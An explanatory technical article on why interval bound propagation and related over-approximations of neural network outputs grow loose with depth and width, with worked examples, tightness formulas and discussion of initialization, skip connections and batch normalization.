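# Why over-approximation bounds grow loose in deep and wide neural networks

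## What a verifier computes and how looseness is measured

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a network behaves as required on every input in some region. Testing can only try inputs one at a time, so it can miss failures. Image classifiers can change their answer after alterations too small for a person to notice, and a search for such alterations can fail to find them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight for which a standard attack of 200 steps with ten random restarts failed to change the network's answer. An exhaustive search over changes of the same size found one that made the network answer "two".

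A proof has to cover infinitely many inputs, so a verifier works with sets of values instead of single values. Fast verifiers compute an over-approximation, which is a set or interval that contains every value the network can produce on the input region, and possibly more. In a deep or wide network, this surplus tends to grow until the set is too large to prove anything.

### The verification problem

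We consider a classifier that computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Its layers alternate between affine and ReLU. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. A ReLU layer applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry, which sets negative entries to zero. The input z to a neuron's ReLU is called the neuron's pre-activation.

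Verification starts with an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly and a perturbation radius ε. The input region is usually a box containing every x whose coordinates each lie within ε of those of x₀, though some work uses a Euclidean ball. The verifier must prove that the correct class keeps the highest score throughout the region, which means that the correct score minus any other score must have a minimum above zero. Many other requirements have the same form. For example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

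Finding that minimum exactly takes a lot of computation, so a fast verifier computes a lower bound on it instead. The method is sound if its bounds never exclude a value the network can reach. A sound lower bound above zero proves the claim, because the true minimum is at least as high. If the bound is below zero, the region may contain an input that breaks the claim, or the bound may just be loose, so the verifier has to return "not proved". Looseness can therefore prevent a proof of a true claim, but it never produces a false proof. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the right class leads the wrong one by at least 0.3 everywhere in the region. The proof fails because the computed bound still allows the wrong class to lead by 0.6.

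### Interval bound propagation

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries one lower and one upper bound per neuron through the network, layer by layer. Write a layer's intervals as a vector of centres c and a vector of radii r (half the width of each interval). An affine layer transforms them as follows:

- new centre = Wc + b
- new radius = |W|r

Here |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values appear because the worst case moves each incoming value up or down depending on the sign of its weight. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval, and [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

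A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to see this at work. The weights below come from Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*; the constant 4 is an addition. The pre-activations are

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

and the two class scores are ReLU(z₁) + 4 and ReLU(z₂). The input box has its centre at (0.5, −0.5) and radius 1.5, so x₁ runs from −1 to 2 and x₂ from −2 to 1. Class 1 wins everywhere in the box if the score difference

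d = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 4

stays above zero.

For z₁ the centre is 0.5 + 3.5 + 6 = 10 and the radius is (1 + 7) × 1.5 = 12, which gives the interval [−2, 22]. For z₂ the centre is −4 and the radius is (5 + 1) × 1.5 = 9, which gives [−13, 5]. After the ReLUs the intervals are [0, 22] and [0, 5], with centres 11 and 2.5, and each radius equals its centre. The difference d then has centre 11 − 2.5 + 4 = 12.5 and radius 11 + 2.5 = 13.5, so IBP returns [−1, 26]. Because the lower end is negative, IBP does not prove the property.

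The claim is nevertheless true, because d actually ranges over [3, 25], with its minimum at the corner (2, 1) and its maximum at (1, −2). IBP's lower bound of −1 comes from pairing an output of 0 from the first neuron with an output of 5 from the second. No input produces both, because the second neuron outputs 5 only at the corner (2, −2), where the first outputs its maximum of 22. IBP bounds each neuron separately, so it can't account for such dependencies between neurons.

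Without the added 4, d falls to −1 at (2, 1). Zhou and colleagues try to prove that this original version never goes negative, and they attribute their failure to a loose bound. The claim is false, so even a perfect bound could not have proved it. A failed proof alone does not show whether the bound is loose or the claim is false.

Gowal and colleagues also recommend an improvement that takes little computation. A verifier can merge the subtraction into the last affine layer and bound the difference between two scores directly, instead of bounding each score and subtracting the bounds. This helps when the two scores depend on the same hidden neurons. In the example, each score depends on a different hidden neuron, so merging changes nothing.

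### Unstable neurons and the lines around them

Both hidden neurons in the example are unstable because their computed pre-activation intervals contain both negative and positive values, so the verifier cannot determine whether each ReLU is on or off. A neuron is stable if l ≥ 0, in which case the ReLU returns its input unchanged, or if u ≤ 0, in which case it always outputs zero. Either way, the ReLU is linear over the region and needs no approximation.

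Whether a neuron is stable depends on the perturbation radius ε. The intervals for z₁ and z₂ are centered at 10 and −4 with radii 8ε and 6ε, so the first neuron is always on when ε ≤ 1.25 and the second is always off when ε ≤ 2/3. For any radius up to 2/3, the example network is therefore affine over the whole box, and IBP happens to bound it exactly.

IBP encloses an unstable ReLU in a rectangle, which discards the relation between the neuron's input and its output. A linear relaxation keeps some of that relation by enclosing the graph of the ReLU between straight lines. All the common versions share one upper line, which joins the two ends of the graph:

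ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

They differ underneath. The triangle relaxation, which Rüdiger Ehlers proposed in 2017, uses two lower lines together, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. No convex shape around a single ReLU can be smaller, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The parallelogram has a single lower line, parallel to the upper one:

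ReLU(z) ≥ uz/(u − l).

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which is built on it. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which drops the requirement that the lines be parallel. Its lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the slope can differ from neuron to neuron. DeepPoly, a widely used verifier, also allows this.

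With one line below and one above, a verifier can use back-substitution. It starts from the quantity it wants to bound and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines and each pre-activation with its affine formula, until only the network's inputs remain. The sign of the coefficient decides which line to use. For a lower bound on d, ReLU(z₁) has a plus sign and takes its lower line, here z₁ itself (α = 1). ReLU(z₂) has a minus sign and takes its upper line, 5(z₂ + 13)/18. Substituting the formulas for z₁ and z₂ gives

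d ≥ −(7/18)x₁ − (121/18)x₂ + 25/3.

The verifier turns the expression into a number only at this point. The minimum of a·x + k over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε is a·x₀ − ε‖a‖₁ + k, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. (For a Euclidean ball, the ordinary length of a replaces that sum.) The result is 5/6, which proves the claim.

| Method | Lower bound on d | Verdict |
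|---|---|---|
| IBP | −1 | not proved |
| Back-substitution with parallel lines (Fast-Lin) | 0.75 | proved |
| Back-substitution with lower slope 1 for z₁ (CROWN) | 0.83 | proved |
| True minimum | 3 | |

Back-substitution does better here because it keeps x₁ and x₂ in the formula as symbols, so contributions that reach d through different neurons can cancel before the verifier takes a worst case. The remaining gap, from 0.83 to 3, comes from the lines around the unstable neurons. For the largest value of d, however, back-substitution with the parallel lines gives 26.03, slightly worse than IBP's 26.

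The lines depend on l and u, so a verifier needs bounds on every pre-activation before it can draw them. It computes these bounds by running the same procedure on each hidden neuron, layer by layer. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies this repeated work as the main bottleneck of DeepPoly. Because later bounds depend on earlier ones, a loose interval in an early layer can also make a later neuron appear unstable when it is stable.

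### Bound width and tightness

The obvious measure of looseness is bound width, the upper bound minus the lower bound. For d under IBP it is 26 − (−1) = 27. This number means little on its own because it depends on the scale of the scores. Halving both scores reduces the width to 13.5 without changing any of the classifier's decisions, but no claim becomes easier to prove, because the margin between the classes halves as well.

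Mao and colleagues therefore compare the IBP box with the optimal box, the smallest set of per-output intervals that contains all true outputs. Their measure is

tightness = width of the optimal box / width of the IBP box.

A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and values near 0 mean it is very loose. For d, the optimal interval is [3, 25], so tightness is 22/27, or about 0.81. Doubling the scores doubles both widths, so the ratio does not change.

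"Tightness" has more than one meaning in the literature. Mao and colleagues note that Shi and others (2021) used it for the bound width itself. A technique that reduces tightness in that sense may not improve the ratio.

The tightness ratio counts slack at both ends of the interval, even when only one end matters to the proof. In the example, IBP overshoots by 4 at the bottom, which matters to the proof, and by 1 at the top, which does not. A network with poor tightness can still be easy to verify if its margins are wide enough. Tightness is still the right measure for studying how looseness grows with depth and width, because it shows how much of the computed interval the network's outputs can actually reach.

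### Why the optimal box is expensive

Verifiers do not simply compute the optimal box, because doing so is at least as hard as exact verification. Mao and colleagues prove that an optimal box on the score differences settles the verification question exactly.

To find the exact answer in the example, we can check each on/off pattern of the two unstable neurons. There are four, although the one with the first neuron off and the second on never occurs. Within each pattern the network is affine, so its extremes are easy to find. With n unstable neurons there can be 2ⁿ patterns. Exact verifiers are designed to avoid checking them all, with mixed success. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, can need a few hours for one input to a network of 300 hidden neurons.

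Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that the proof relies on guessing a real-valued input as evidence, without showing that such an input can be written down compactly. They guess the on/off pattern instead and solve the rest with linear programming, which runs in polynomial time. They also repair the hardness half of the proof and show that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so the hardness does not come from depth.

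Approximation is also hard in general. Weng and colleagues consider the smallest input change that alters the network's answer, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. They show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of its size within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

To measure tightness on networks of realistic size, Mao and colleagues use a local version. They hold the neurons' on/off pattern fixed as it is at x₀ and compare how fast the optimal box and the IBP box grow as ε rises from zero. This comparison needs only products of weight matrices, but it ignores neurons that become unstable at larger radii. In the example, local tightness at the centre of the box is 1, while the true tightness at radius 1.5 is 0.81.

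Every hidden neuron in the example is unstable, which is an extreme case. Mao and colleagues put the usual share of unstable neurons at about 1% for the networks and radii common in this literature. They checked the local figure against exact computation on a small convolutional network trained for robustness on handwritten digits. The average relative error was at most 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05 and reached 2.2% at twice that radius.

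## Lost correlations: how intervals widen even in a linear network

IBP can return loose bounds even when every ReLU is stable and the network is affine over the whole input region. A small example has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons that both compute x + 1. Both pre-activations are nonnegative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output subtracts the second neuron from the first, which gives 0 for every input. IBP assigns each hidden neuron the interval [0, 2] and the output the interval [0, 2] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2]. Reaching −2 would require the first neuron to be 0, which happens only at x = −1, and the second to be 2, which happens only at x = 1.

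As in the two-neuron example of Zhou and colleagues, IBP misses the dependency between the neurons, but here no neuron is unstable. *Why Intervals Break* (Rossetti, 2026) uses the expression x − x to explain why interval bounds become useless in deep networks. Every layer reuses uncertain quantities from earlier layers, so the error compounds.

### The dependency problem and the wrapping effect

This kind of looseness was familiar in interval arithmetic long before neural network verification. Interval arithmetic is a way of computing guaranteed error bounds that the mathematician Ramon Moore helped to found. *A Bibliography of Publications of Ramon E. Moore* (Beebe, 2026) lists a first report from 1959 and a doctoral thesis from 1962.

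The dependency problem arises because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) illustrates this with x/(1 + x) for x between 1 and 2. The true range is [1/2, 2/3], but dividing [1, 2] by [2, 3] gives [1/3, 1]. Writing the same function as 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x occurs only once, gives the exact range. The looseness therefore depends on how the function is written as well as on the function itself.

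Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, described the problem in similar terms and referred to his 1966 book *Interval Analysis* for the details. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable, so errors no longer cancel when one quantity is subtracted from another. His example was inverting large matrices by Gaussian elimination, which involves many such subtractions. The interval bounds were about as pessimistic as an older general estimate, which allows for a loss of ten decimal digits on a matrix with 50 rows. Actual errors are often much smaller.

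An interval can be wide without being loose. Moore also worked through the recurrence Iₙ = 1 − n·Iₙ₋₁, starting from an interval of width 0.01 for I₀. The interval for I₇ is [−39.6, 10.8], which has width 50.4. It is still tight, because each step uses the previous value only once, and a real error in I₀ would also grow by a factor of 7! = 5040. For the same reason, IBP is exact on a network of any depth with one input and one neuron per layer; correlations can only get lost where a layer has at least two neurons.

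The wrapping effect appears when a calculation encloses its intermediate results in boxes. It first came up in simulations of physical systems, where a program advances a set of possible states through time and puts a new box around the set after every step. The set may turn or shear, but the sides of the box stay parallel to the axes, so the box includes states the system cannot reach. The next step then advances those states too.

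Neher and colleagues credit Moore with first observing the wrapping effect in 1965. Beebe lists a chapter by Moore from that year on changes of coordinates that slow the growth of error bounds. Specialists have worked on reducing the effect ever since, according to Zhang and Yap (2025) in *A Novel Approach to Initial Value Problems*. Lohner (2001), in *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect*, points out that it also arises outside differential equations, such as when a program applies a map repeatedly. A deep network does much the same, with a different map at each layer.

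### Eight rotations that return to the start

Moore's standard example is a rotating rectangle, and Neher and colleagues draw it with steps of 45 degrees. As a network layer, a 45-degree rotation computes

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2.

If both inputs have radius r, each output has radius (r + r)/√2 = √2·r. Both intervals are exact, so after one rotation the IBP box is still the optimal box. But the reachable points form a tilted square with half the area of that box. No input reaches the box's top right corner, where z₁ and z₂ are both at their maximum, because z₁ is largest only when x₁ is at the top of its range and z₂ is largest only when x₁ is at the bottom.

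The second rotation makes the loss visible. Its first output is (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and substituting the formulas above gives

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₂ − x₁)/2 = x₂.

The two halves of x₁ cancel, as in x − x. IBP uses only the intervals for z₁ and z₂, so it cannot cancel the two halves and multiplies the radius by √2 again. The wrapping effect here is the dependency problem spread over two layers.

Eight rotations of 45 degrees return every point to where it started, but IBP multiplies the radius by (√2)⁸ = 16. An input box of radius 1 therefore gets output bounds of radius 16.

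| Rotations | Optimal radius | IBP radius | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 0.06 |

Adding ReLUs between the rotations changes nothing if the biases are large enough. Suppose the input box is centred at zero, the biases keep every hidden interval centred at 12, and a last bias moves the output back to zero. The widest hidden intervals, in the seventh layer, have radius 11.3 and run from 0.7 to 23.3, so IBP's own bounds prove that every ReLU is on. The network returns its input unchanged, so each output lies between −1 and 1, but IBP gives [−16, 16], which is too loose to prove even that the first output stays above −10.

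Back-substitution is exact on this network because stable ReLUs need no approximation. For the first output, the coefficients on the two neurons one layer back are (0.71, 0.71). One layer further back, a pair of terms cancels and the coefficients become (0, 1). After eight layers they are (1, 0), so the expression is x₁. The verifier takes a worst case over the box only after these cancellations. In 1968, Moore similarly wrote of his own programs that the cancellations "must be done symbolically".

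With smaller biases, the loose intervals would also make stable neurons appear unstable. If the hidden values were centred at 2, every ReLU would stay on, because the true radius never exceeds 1.41. But IBP's radius reaches 2.83 in the third layer, so its intervals there would include negative values.

Looseness also depends on the number of layers, even among networks that compute the same function. Rotating by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees multiplies a box's radius by cos θ + sin θ. Four quarter turns make a full turn with no loss, because each one only swaps the coordinates and flips a sign. Splitting the full turn into eight equal steps, one per layer, multiplies the radius by 16, and sixteen steps multiply it by about 72. As the steps get smaller, the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

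Moore's measurements fit this calculation. He followed a point through six radians of a circle in many small steps, and his error bounds grew by a factor of 420. The formula for small steps predicts e⁶, or about 403. He then described the error in coordinates that rotated with the solution. At first this made the bounds grow faster, because the program substituted intervals too early and lost the cancellations the method relied on. Once he worked out the cancellations by hand, the bounds grew by a factor of only about 15.

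### Two products of the same matrices

Mao and colleagues give the general formula for linear networks, which have no ReLUs. Let W₁, …, W_L be the weight matrices in order, and let ε stand for the vector of input radii. The two boxes have the same centre and these radii:

- optimal radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε
- IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

Both lines follow from the rule that an affine layer turns a radius r into |W|r. IBP applies this rule at every layer, which gives the second line. A linear network is equivalent to a single layer whose matrix is the product of the network's weight matrices. IBP is exact on a single layer, so applying the rule once to this product gives the first line. The two lines differ only in whether the absolute values come before or after the multiplication. Biases shift the centres but don't change the radii.

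Specialists in differential equations had found a similar formula earlier. Neher and colleagues note that when a simulation multiplies by the same matrix T at every step, the width of a box grows with the powers of |T|, while real errors grow with the powers of T. The long-run growth per step is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is 1 for the 45-degree rotation but √2 for its matrix of absolute values. Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, therefore treat wrapping as a question of numerical stability. Earlier work had mostly looked for better-fitting shapes, such as ellipsoids and parallelepipeds.

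The excess comes from paths whose weights have opposite signs. A path from input j to output i passes through one neuron in each hidden layer, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. Entry (i, j) of the matrix product is the sum of these path weights. If P is the total of the positive path weights and N is the total size of the negative ones, then input j contributes |P − N| times its radius to the optimal radius of output i, and P + N times its radius to the IBP radius. The difference is twice the smaller of P and N, times the radius of input j.

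The rotation network has 2⁷ = 128 paths from each input to each output, all with weight 1/16 or −1/16. From the first input to the first output, 72 are positive and 56 are negative, so the true contribution is (72 − 56)/16 = 1, but IBP sums their absolute values and gets 128/16 = 8. The second input has 64 paths of each sign to the first output. These cancel, but IBP adds another 8, which gives the radius of 16.

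In a network with L−1 hidden layers of d neurons each, d^(L−1) paths connect each input to each output, so more width or depth gives the paths' contributions more chances to cancel. When the weights are drawn at random, much of the total cancels, and the bounds become looser as the network grows wider or deeper.

The same formulas hold for a ReLU network as long as no neuron is unstable according to IBP's intervals. A neuron that is off blocks every path through it, so only paths through active neurons count. The two-neuron example of Zhou and colleagues had a local tightness of 1 at the centre of its box because the second neuron is off there, which leaves each input with a single path and no other path to cancel it.

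### When IBP loses nothing

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if the IBP box equals the optimal box for every input box. In a two-layer linear network, the path from input j to output i through hidden neuron k has weight (W₂)ᵢₖ(W₁)ₖⱼ. The network is propagation invariant exactly when, for every pair (i, j), no two of these weights have opposite signs, because only then does the absolute value of their sum equal the sum of their absolute values. The same condition applies to deeper linear networks, but it is harder to meet because they have more paths.

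Networks with no negative weights satisfy the condition, since every path weight is a product of non-negative numbers. Their interval bounds stay exact even with unstable ReLUs, because raising an input can never lower any neuron. All neurons therefore reach their minimum together at the lowest corner of the input box and their maximum at the highest corner. But such networks can represent far fewer functions and perform worse, as Mao and colleagues note. A verifier also has to bound the difference between two class scores, and that subtraction introduces negative weights into the last layer.

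Non-negative weights are sufficient but not necessary for exact interval bounds. In a linear network, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden neuron leaves all path weights unchanged. Flipping the sign of an input or output reverses every path through it, so paths between the same input and output still agree in sign. If no weight is zero, every two-layer linear network with exact bounds is a non-negative network with the signs of some inputs, hidden neurons and outputs reversed.

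The sign of entry (i, j) in the product W₂W₁ must therefore equal a sign for output i times a sign for input j. With d inputs and d outputs there are 2d such signs, but reversing all of them changes nothing, so only 2d − 1 of the d² entries can have their signs chosen freely. Mao and colleagues reach the same count by showing that one row and one column of the product determine the signs of all the other entries. For d = 10, only 19 of the 100 signs are free.

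The restriction already matters with two inputs and two outputs. Propagation invariance requires the four entries of the product to multiply to a positive number. Mao and colleagues give a counterexample with rows (1, 2) and (−3, 4), whose entries multiply to −24. The first input raises one output and lowers the other, while the second input raises both. One way to build this matrix from two layers without zero weights is

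- W₁ with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1)
- W₂ with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 3.5)

Only one of the eight weights is negative. For an input box of radius 1, the optimal radii are 3 and 7, while IBP returns 4 and 8. Other choices of non-zero weights change the size of the excess but cannot remove it from both outputs.

IBP is also exact when zero weights leave only one non-zero path from each input to each output, as happens if W₁ is the identity matrix and W₂ is the counterexample itself. In a dense network, IBP is exact only if the weights follow the sign pattern. Training on IBP bounds moves the weights towards this pattern but reduces accuracy.

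## How fast tightness falls with width and depth in untrained networks

A network starts training with random weights, which almost never follow the sign pattern that makes interval bounds exact. The average width of the bounds can still be calculated from the distribution of the weights. Mao and colleagues did this for linear networks and found that tightness falls with the square root of the number of neurons in a layer and exponentially with the number of layers.

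### One hidden layer

In a linear network with one hidden layer of d neurons, each input reaches each output along d paths, one through each hidden neuron. The weight of a path is the product of the two network weights along it, and all network weights here are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the product formulas, the optimal radius depends on the absolute value of the sum of the path weights, while the IBP radius depends on the sum of their absolute values.

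A standard normal number has an average absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80, so a path weight has an average absolute value of 2/π. The IBP sum over all d paths therefore averages 2d/π.

In the true sum, positive and negative path weights partly cancel. If we hold the second layer's weights y₁, …, y_d fixed, the sum is a normal random number with standard deviation √(y₁² + … + y_d²), which is close to √d in a wide layer. Its average absolute value is therefore about √(2d/π). Dividing the two averages gives

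τ(d) ≈ √(π/(2d)).

With 500 hidden neurons, the IBP sum averages 318 and the true sum has an average size of about 18, so tightness is about 0.056. Similarly, a walker who takes 500 steps in random directions typically ends up only about 22 steps from the start.

The exact formula is τ(d) = √π · Γ((d+1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Hidden neurons | Tightness |
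|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 0.387 |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 |

Quadrupling the number of neurons roughly halves the tightness. The numbers of inputs and outputs have no effect, and neither does the standard deviation of the weights, because it multiplies both sums equally.

The theorem concerns the average optimal width over all random networks divided by the average IBP width. Mao and colleagues note that this ratio generally differs from the average tightness of the individual networks. For networks with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, the ratio is π/4, or about 0.785, while the average tightness is about 0.781. Individual networks can be far from either number. For example, IBP is exact on the half of these networks whose two path weights have the same sign. With many inputs and a wide hidden layer, both widths are sums of many terms and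 stay close to their averages, so the distinction matters less.

The same formula appears in a network whose two layers depend closely on each other. Mao and colleagues consider data that lie in a random k-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. The first layer reduces each data point to k coordinates, and the second layer reconstructs the point from them without error, but boxes still grow as they pass through the network. When the larger space has very many dimensions, the radius of the optimal box around the output is about √(2k/π) times the input radius, and that of the IBP box is 2k/π times the input radius. For k = 100 these factors are about 8 and 64, and their ratio is again τ(k).

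### More layers

For a linear network with L weight matrices, Mao and colleagues prove that tightness, again as a ratio of averages, is at most

τ(d_min)^⌊L/2⌋.

Here d_min is the number of neurons in the narrowest hidden layer and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. The proof groups the matrices into consecutive pairs and applies the one-hidden-layer result to each pair. The layers are independent, so the averages for the pairs multiply. If L is odd, one matrix remains unpaired and does not strengthen the result.

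A network with six weight matrices and 500 neurons in each hidden layer therefore has a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018. On average, its IBP box is more than 5,000 times as wide as the optimal box.

The true figure is much smaller still, because the proof ignores all cancellation between one pair and the next. A heuristic calculation, which is not part of the theorem, gives an estimate for wide layers. With L − 1 hidden layers of d neurons, the IBP sum grows in proportion to the number of paths, d^(L−1), and the true sum grows with its square root. If we treat the true sum as a normal random number, as before, tightness is roughly

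(π/(2d))^((L−1)/2),

which is one factor of √(π/(2d)) for each hidden layer. There is a good reason to trust this for normal weights. A random normal matrix stretches every vector by the same factor on average, whatever the earlier layers did to it, so each hidden layer contributes its own factor of τ(d).

| Weight matrices (500 neurons per hidden layer) | Proved upper limit | Heuristic estimate |
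|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.00018 |
| 6 | 0.00018 | 0.00000055 |

Adding depth therefore reduces tightness far more than adding width. Widening a single hidden layer from 500 to 1,000 neurons divides tightness by 1.4, but placing the extra 500 neurons in a second hidden layer divides it by about 18.

### ReLUs and a test on a convolutional network

ReLUs improve tightness slightly because they switch off some paths. Mao and colleagues analyze a network with one hidden layer, normal weights and no biases. For any fixed nonzero input, each hidden neuron is on with probability 1/2, so about half the paths remain. This roughly halves the IBP sum but divides the true sum by only about √2. Local tightness, which applies to very small regions around an input, is therefore larger than in the linear network by a factor that approaches √2 as the layer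 gets wider. For 500 neurons, it is about 0.079 instead of 0.056.

In simulations on images of handwritten digits, the estimated factor was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with a predicted 1.414. The convolutional result is useful because such a network does not fully meet the theorem's assumptions.

They also varied the width and depth of CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network popular in certified training, using small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Before training, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, both with and without ReLUs.

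### How bound width grows from layer to layer

How fast the IBP box grows is a simpler question than how tight it is. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives a growth factor for each layer of an untrained ReLU network.

Let n be the fan-in, the number of values each neuron receives. In a fully connected layer, n is the size of the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives values from only a small patch, so for a 3 × 3 patch with 64 channels, n = 3 × 3 × 64 = 576.

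IBP's rule for affine layers multiplies the average bound width by n·E|W|, where E|W| is the average absolute value of a weight.

The ReLU step then halves the average width. Because the weights are as likely to be positive as negative, an interval [−2, 5] is as likely as its mirror image [−5, 2]. ReLU turns the first into [0, 5] and the second into [0, 2]. The two results have a total width of 7, which is the width of one original interval, so on average half of the width survives. The same argument works for any interval and its mirror image. From one layer's pre-activations to the next, bound width therefore grows by a factor of

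(n/2)·E|W|.

Standard weight initializations make this factor large. Shi and colleagues used a version of Xavier initialization, a common default that aims to keep signals at a stable size. Their figures correspond to weights drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the layer's fan-in. The average absolute weight is then 1/(2√n), which gives a growth factor of √n/4. Their largest layer has a fan-in of 32,768, so it multiplies the width of the bounds by 45.25.

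| Initialization | Growth factor | At n = 576 | At n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | √n/4 | 6.0 | 45.25 |
| Xavier, normal | √(n/(2π)) | 9.6 | 72.2 |
| Kaiming, normal | √(n/π) | 13.5 | 102.1 |
| IBP initialization | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These factors multiply from layer to layer. The seven-layer network of Shi and colleagues has five convolutional layers, a large fully connected layer and a final classification layer. With uniform Xavier weights, its bounds become about 117,000 times as wide between the first and last hidden layers.

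Kaiming initialization draws weights with a standard deviation of √(2/n), which keeps the signals in a ReLU network at the same size from layer to layer. The true ranges then also stay roughly the same size, while IBP's intervals grow by a factor of √(n/π) per layer, so tightness should fall by that factor. This matches the estimate from counting paths, where each hidden layer of d neurons multiplies tightness by √(π/d) after the √2 correction for ReLUs.

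### Constant bound width with the same tightness

Shi and colleagues propose choosing the weights so that the growth factor is exactly 1. For normal weights with standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Setting (n/2)·σ√(2/π) equal to 1 gives

σ = √(2π)/n.

This is the IBP initialization in the table. In 100 random trials on a seven-layer network, the measured growth factors were between 1.00 and 1.01.

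The smaller weights also shrink the signal. In a ReLU network without biases, each layer multiplies the signal's variance by nσ²/2, which is π/n with these weights, so it multiplies the signal's size by √(π/n). At a fan-in of 576, each layer leaves the bound width unchanged but reduces the signal to 7% of its previous size. With Kaiming weights, the signal stays the same size and the bound width grows 13.5 times per layer, so the ratio of bound width to signal size grows equally fast in both cases.

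Mao and colleagues point out that rescaling the weights, like rescaling the class scores, leaves tightness unchanged. IBP initialization helps by keeping the bounds at a manageable size when certified training begins, not by making them tighter.

Mao and colleagues also measured tightness and the loss computed from IBP bounds in networks with this initialization. Tightness fell exponentially with depth and polynomially with width, but the loss improved slightly with depth and barely changed with width. A steady IBP loss in an untrained network is therefore no evidence that the bounds are tight.

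### Skip connections

A skip connection, or residual connection, adds a layer's input to its output. IBP bounds the two terms separately and adds the widths of their bounds. With IBP initialization, the two bounds are about equally wide, so the bound on the sum is about twice as wide as either. Shi and colleagues point out that this factor of 2 does not depend on the fan-in, and that dividing the sum by 2 removes it. Like any uniform rescaling, the division leaves tightness unchanged.

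IBP can also loosen the bounds when a residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, because it ignores the output's dependence on that input. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the layer computes −x/2. The sum is x/2, which has radius 0.5, but IBP adds the radii 1 and 0.5 to get 1.5. Back-substitution avoids this error because it adds the coefficients 1 and −1/2 before taking a worst case. *CNN-Cert* (2018) extends this approach to residual blocks in convolutional networks by bounding each block with linear functions of its input.

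Even under IBP, skip connections can make tightness fall much more slowly. As a heuristic calculation for wide linear networks, suppose each of ten blocks computes x + Wx, with random weights W small enough that IBP only doubles the interval radius per block. IBP then multiplies the radius by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The optimal radius grows only about 4.2 times, because the skip connections carry x through unchanged and the random contributions of the ten blocks partly cancel. Tightness is therefore about 0.004, compared with about 3 × 10⁻¹² for ten ordinary linear layers with 576 neurons each.

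The scale of the weights matters here because it changes the size of Wx relative to x. If the weights in W are ten times smaller, the IBP radius grows by a factor of 2.6 and the optimal radius by about 1.3, so the tightness is about 0.5. As W shrinks, each block approaches the identity function, for which IBP is exact.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and variance. It estimates the neuron's original mean and variance from batches of data during training, but these are fixed numbers in the finished network. A verifier can therefore simply scale and shift the upper and lower bounds, as *CNN-Cert* does. If the scaling is the same for every neuron in a layer, tightness does not change.

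IBP initialization shrinks the signals, and batch normalization enlarges them again, together with their bounds. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken the effect of their initialization. They measured the logarithm of the growth in bound width from the input to the last layer of their seven-layer network, with batch normalization at every layer. In the first epoch (one pass through the training data), it was 16.29 with standard initialization and 11.56 with IBP initialization. If these are natural logarithms, the widths grew by factors of about 12 million and 100,000. A few epochs later, the logarithms were 11.90 and 11.24.

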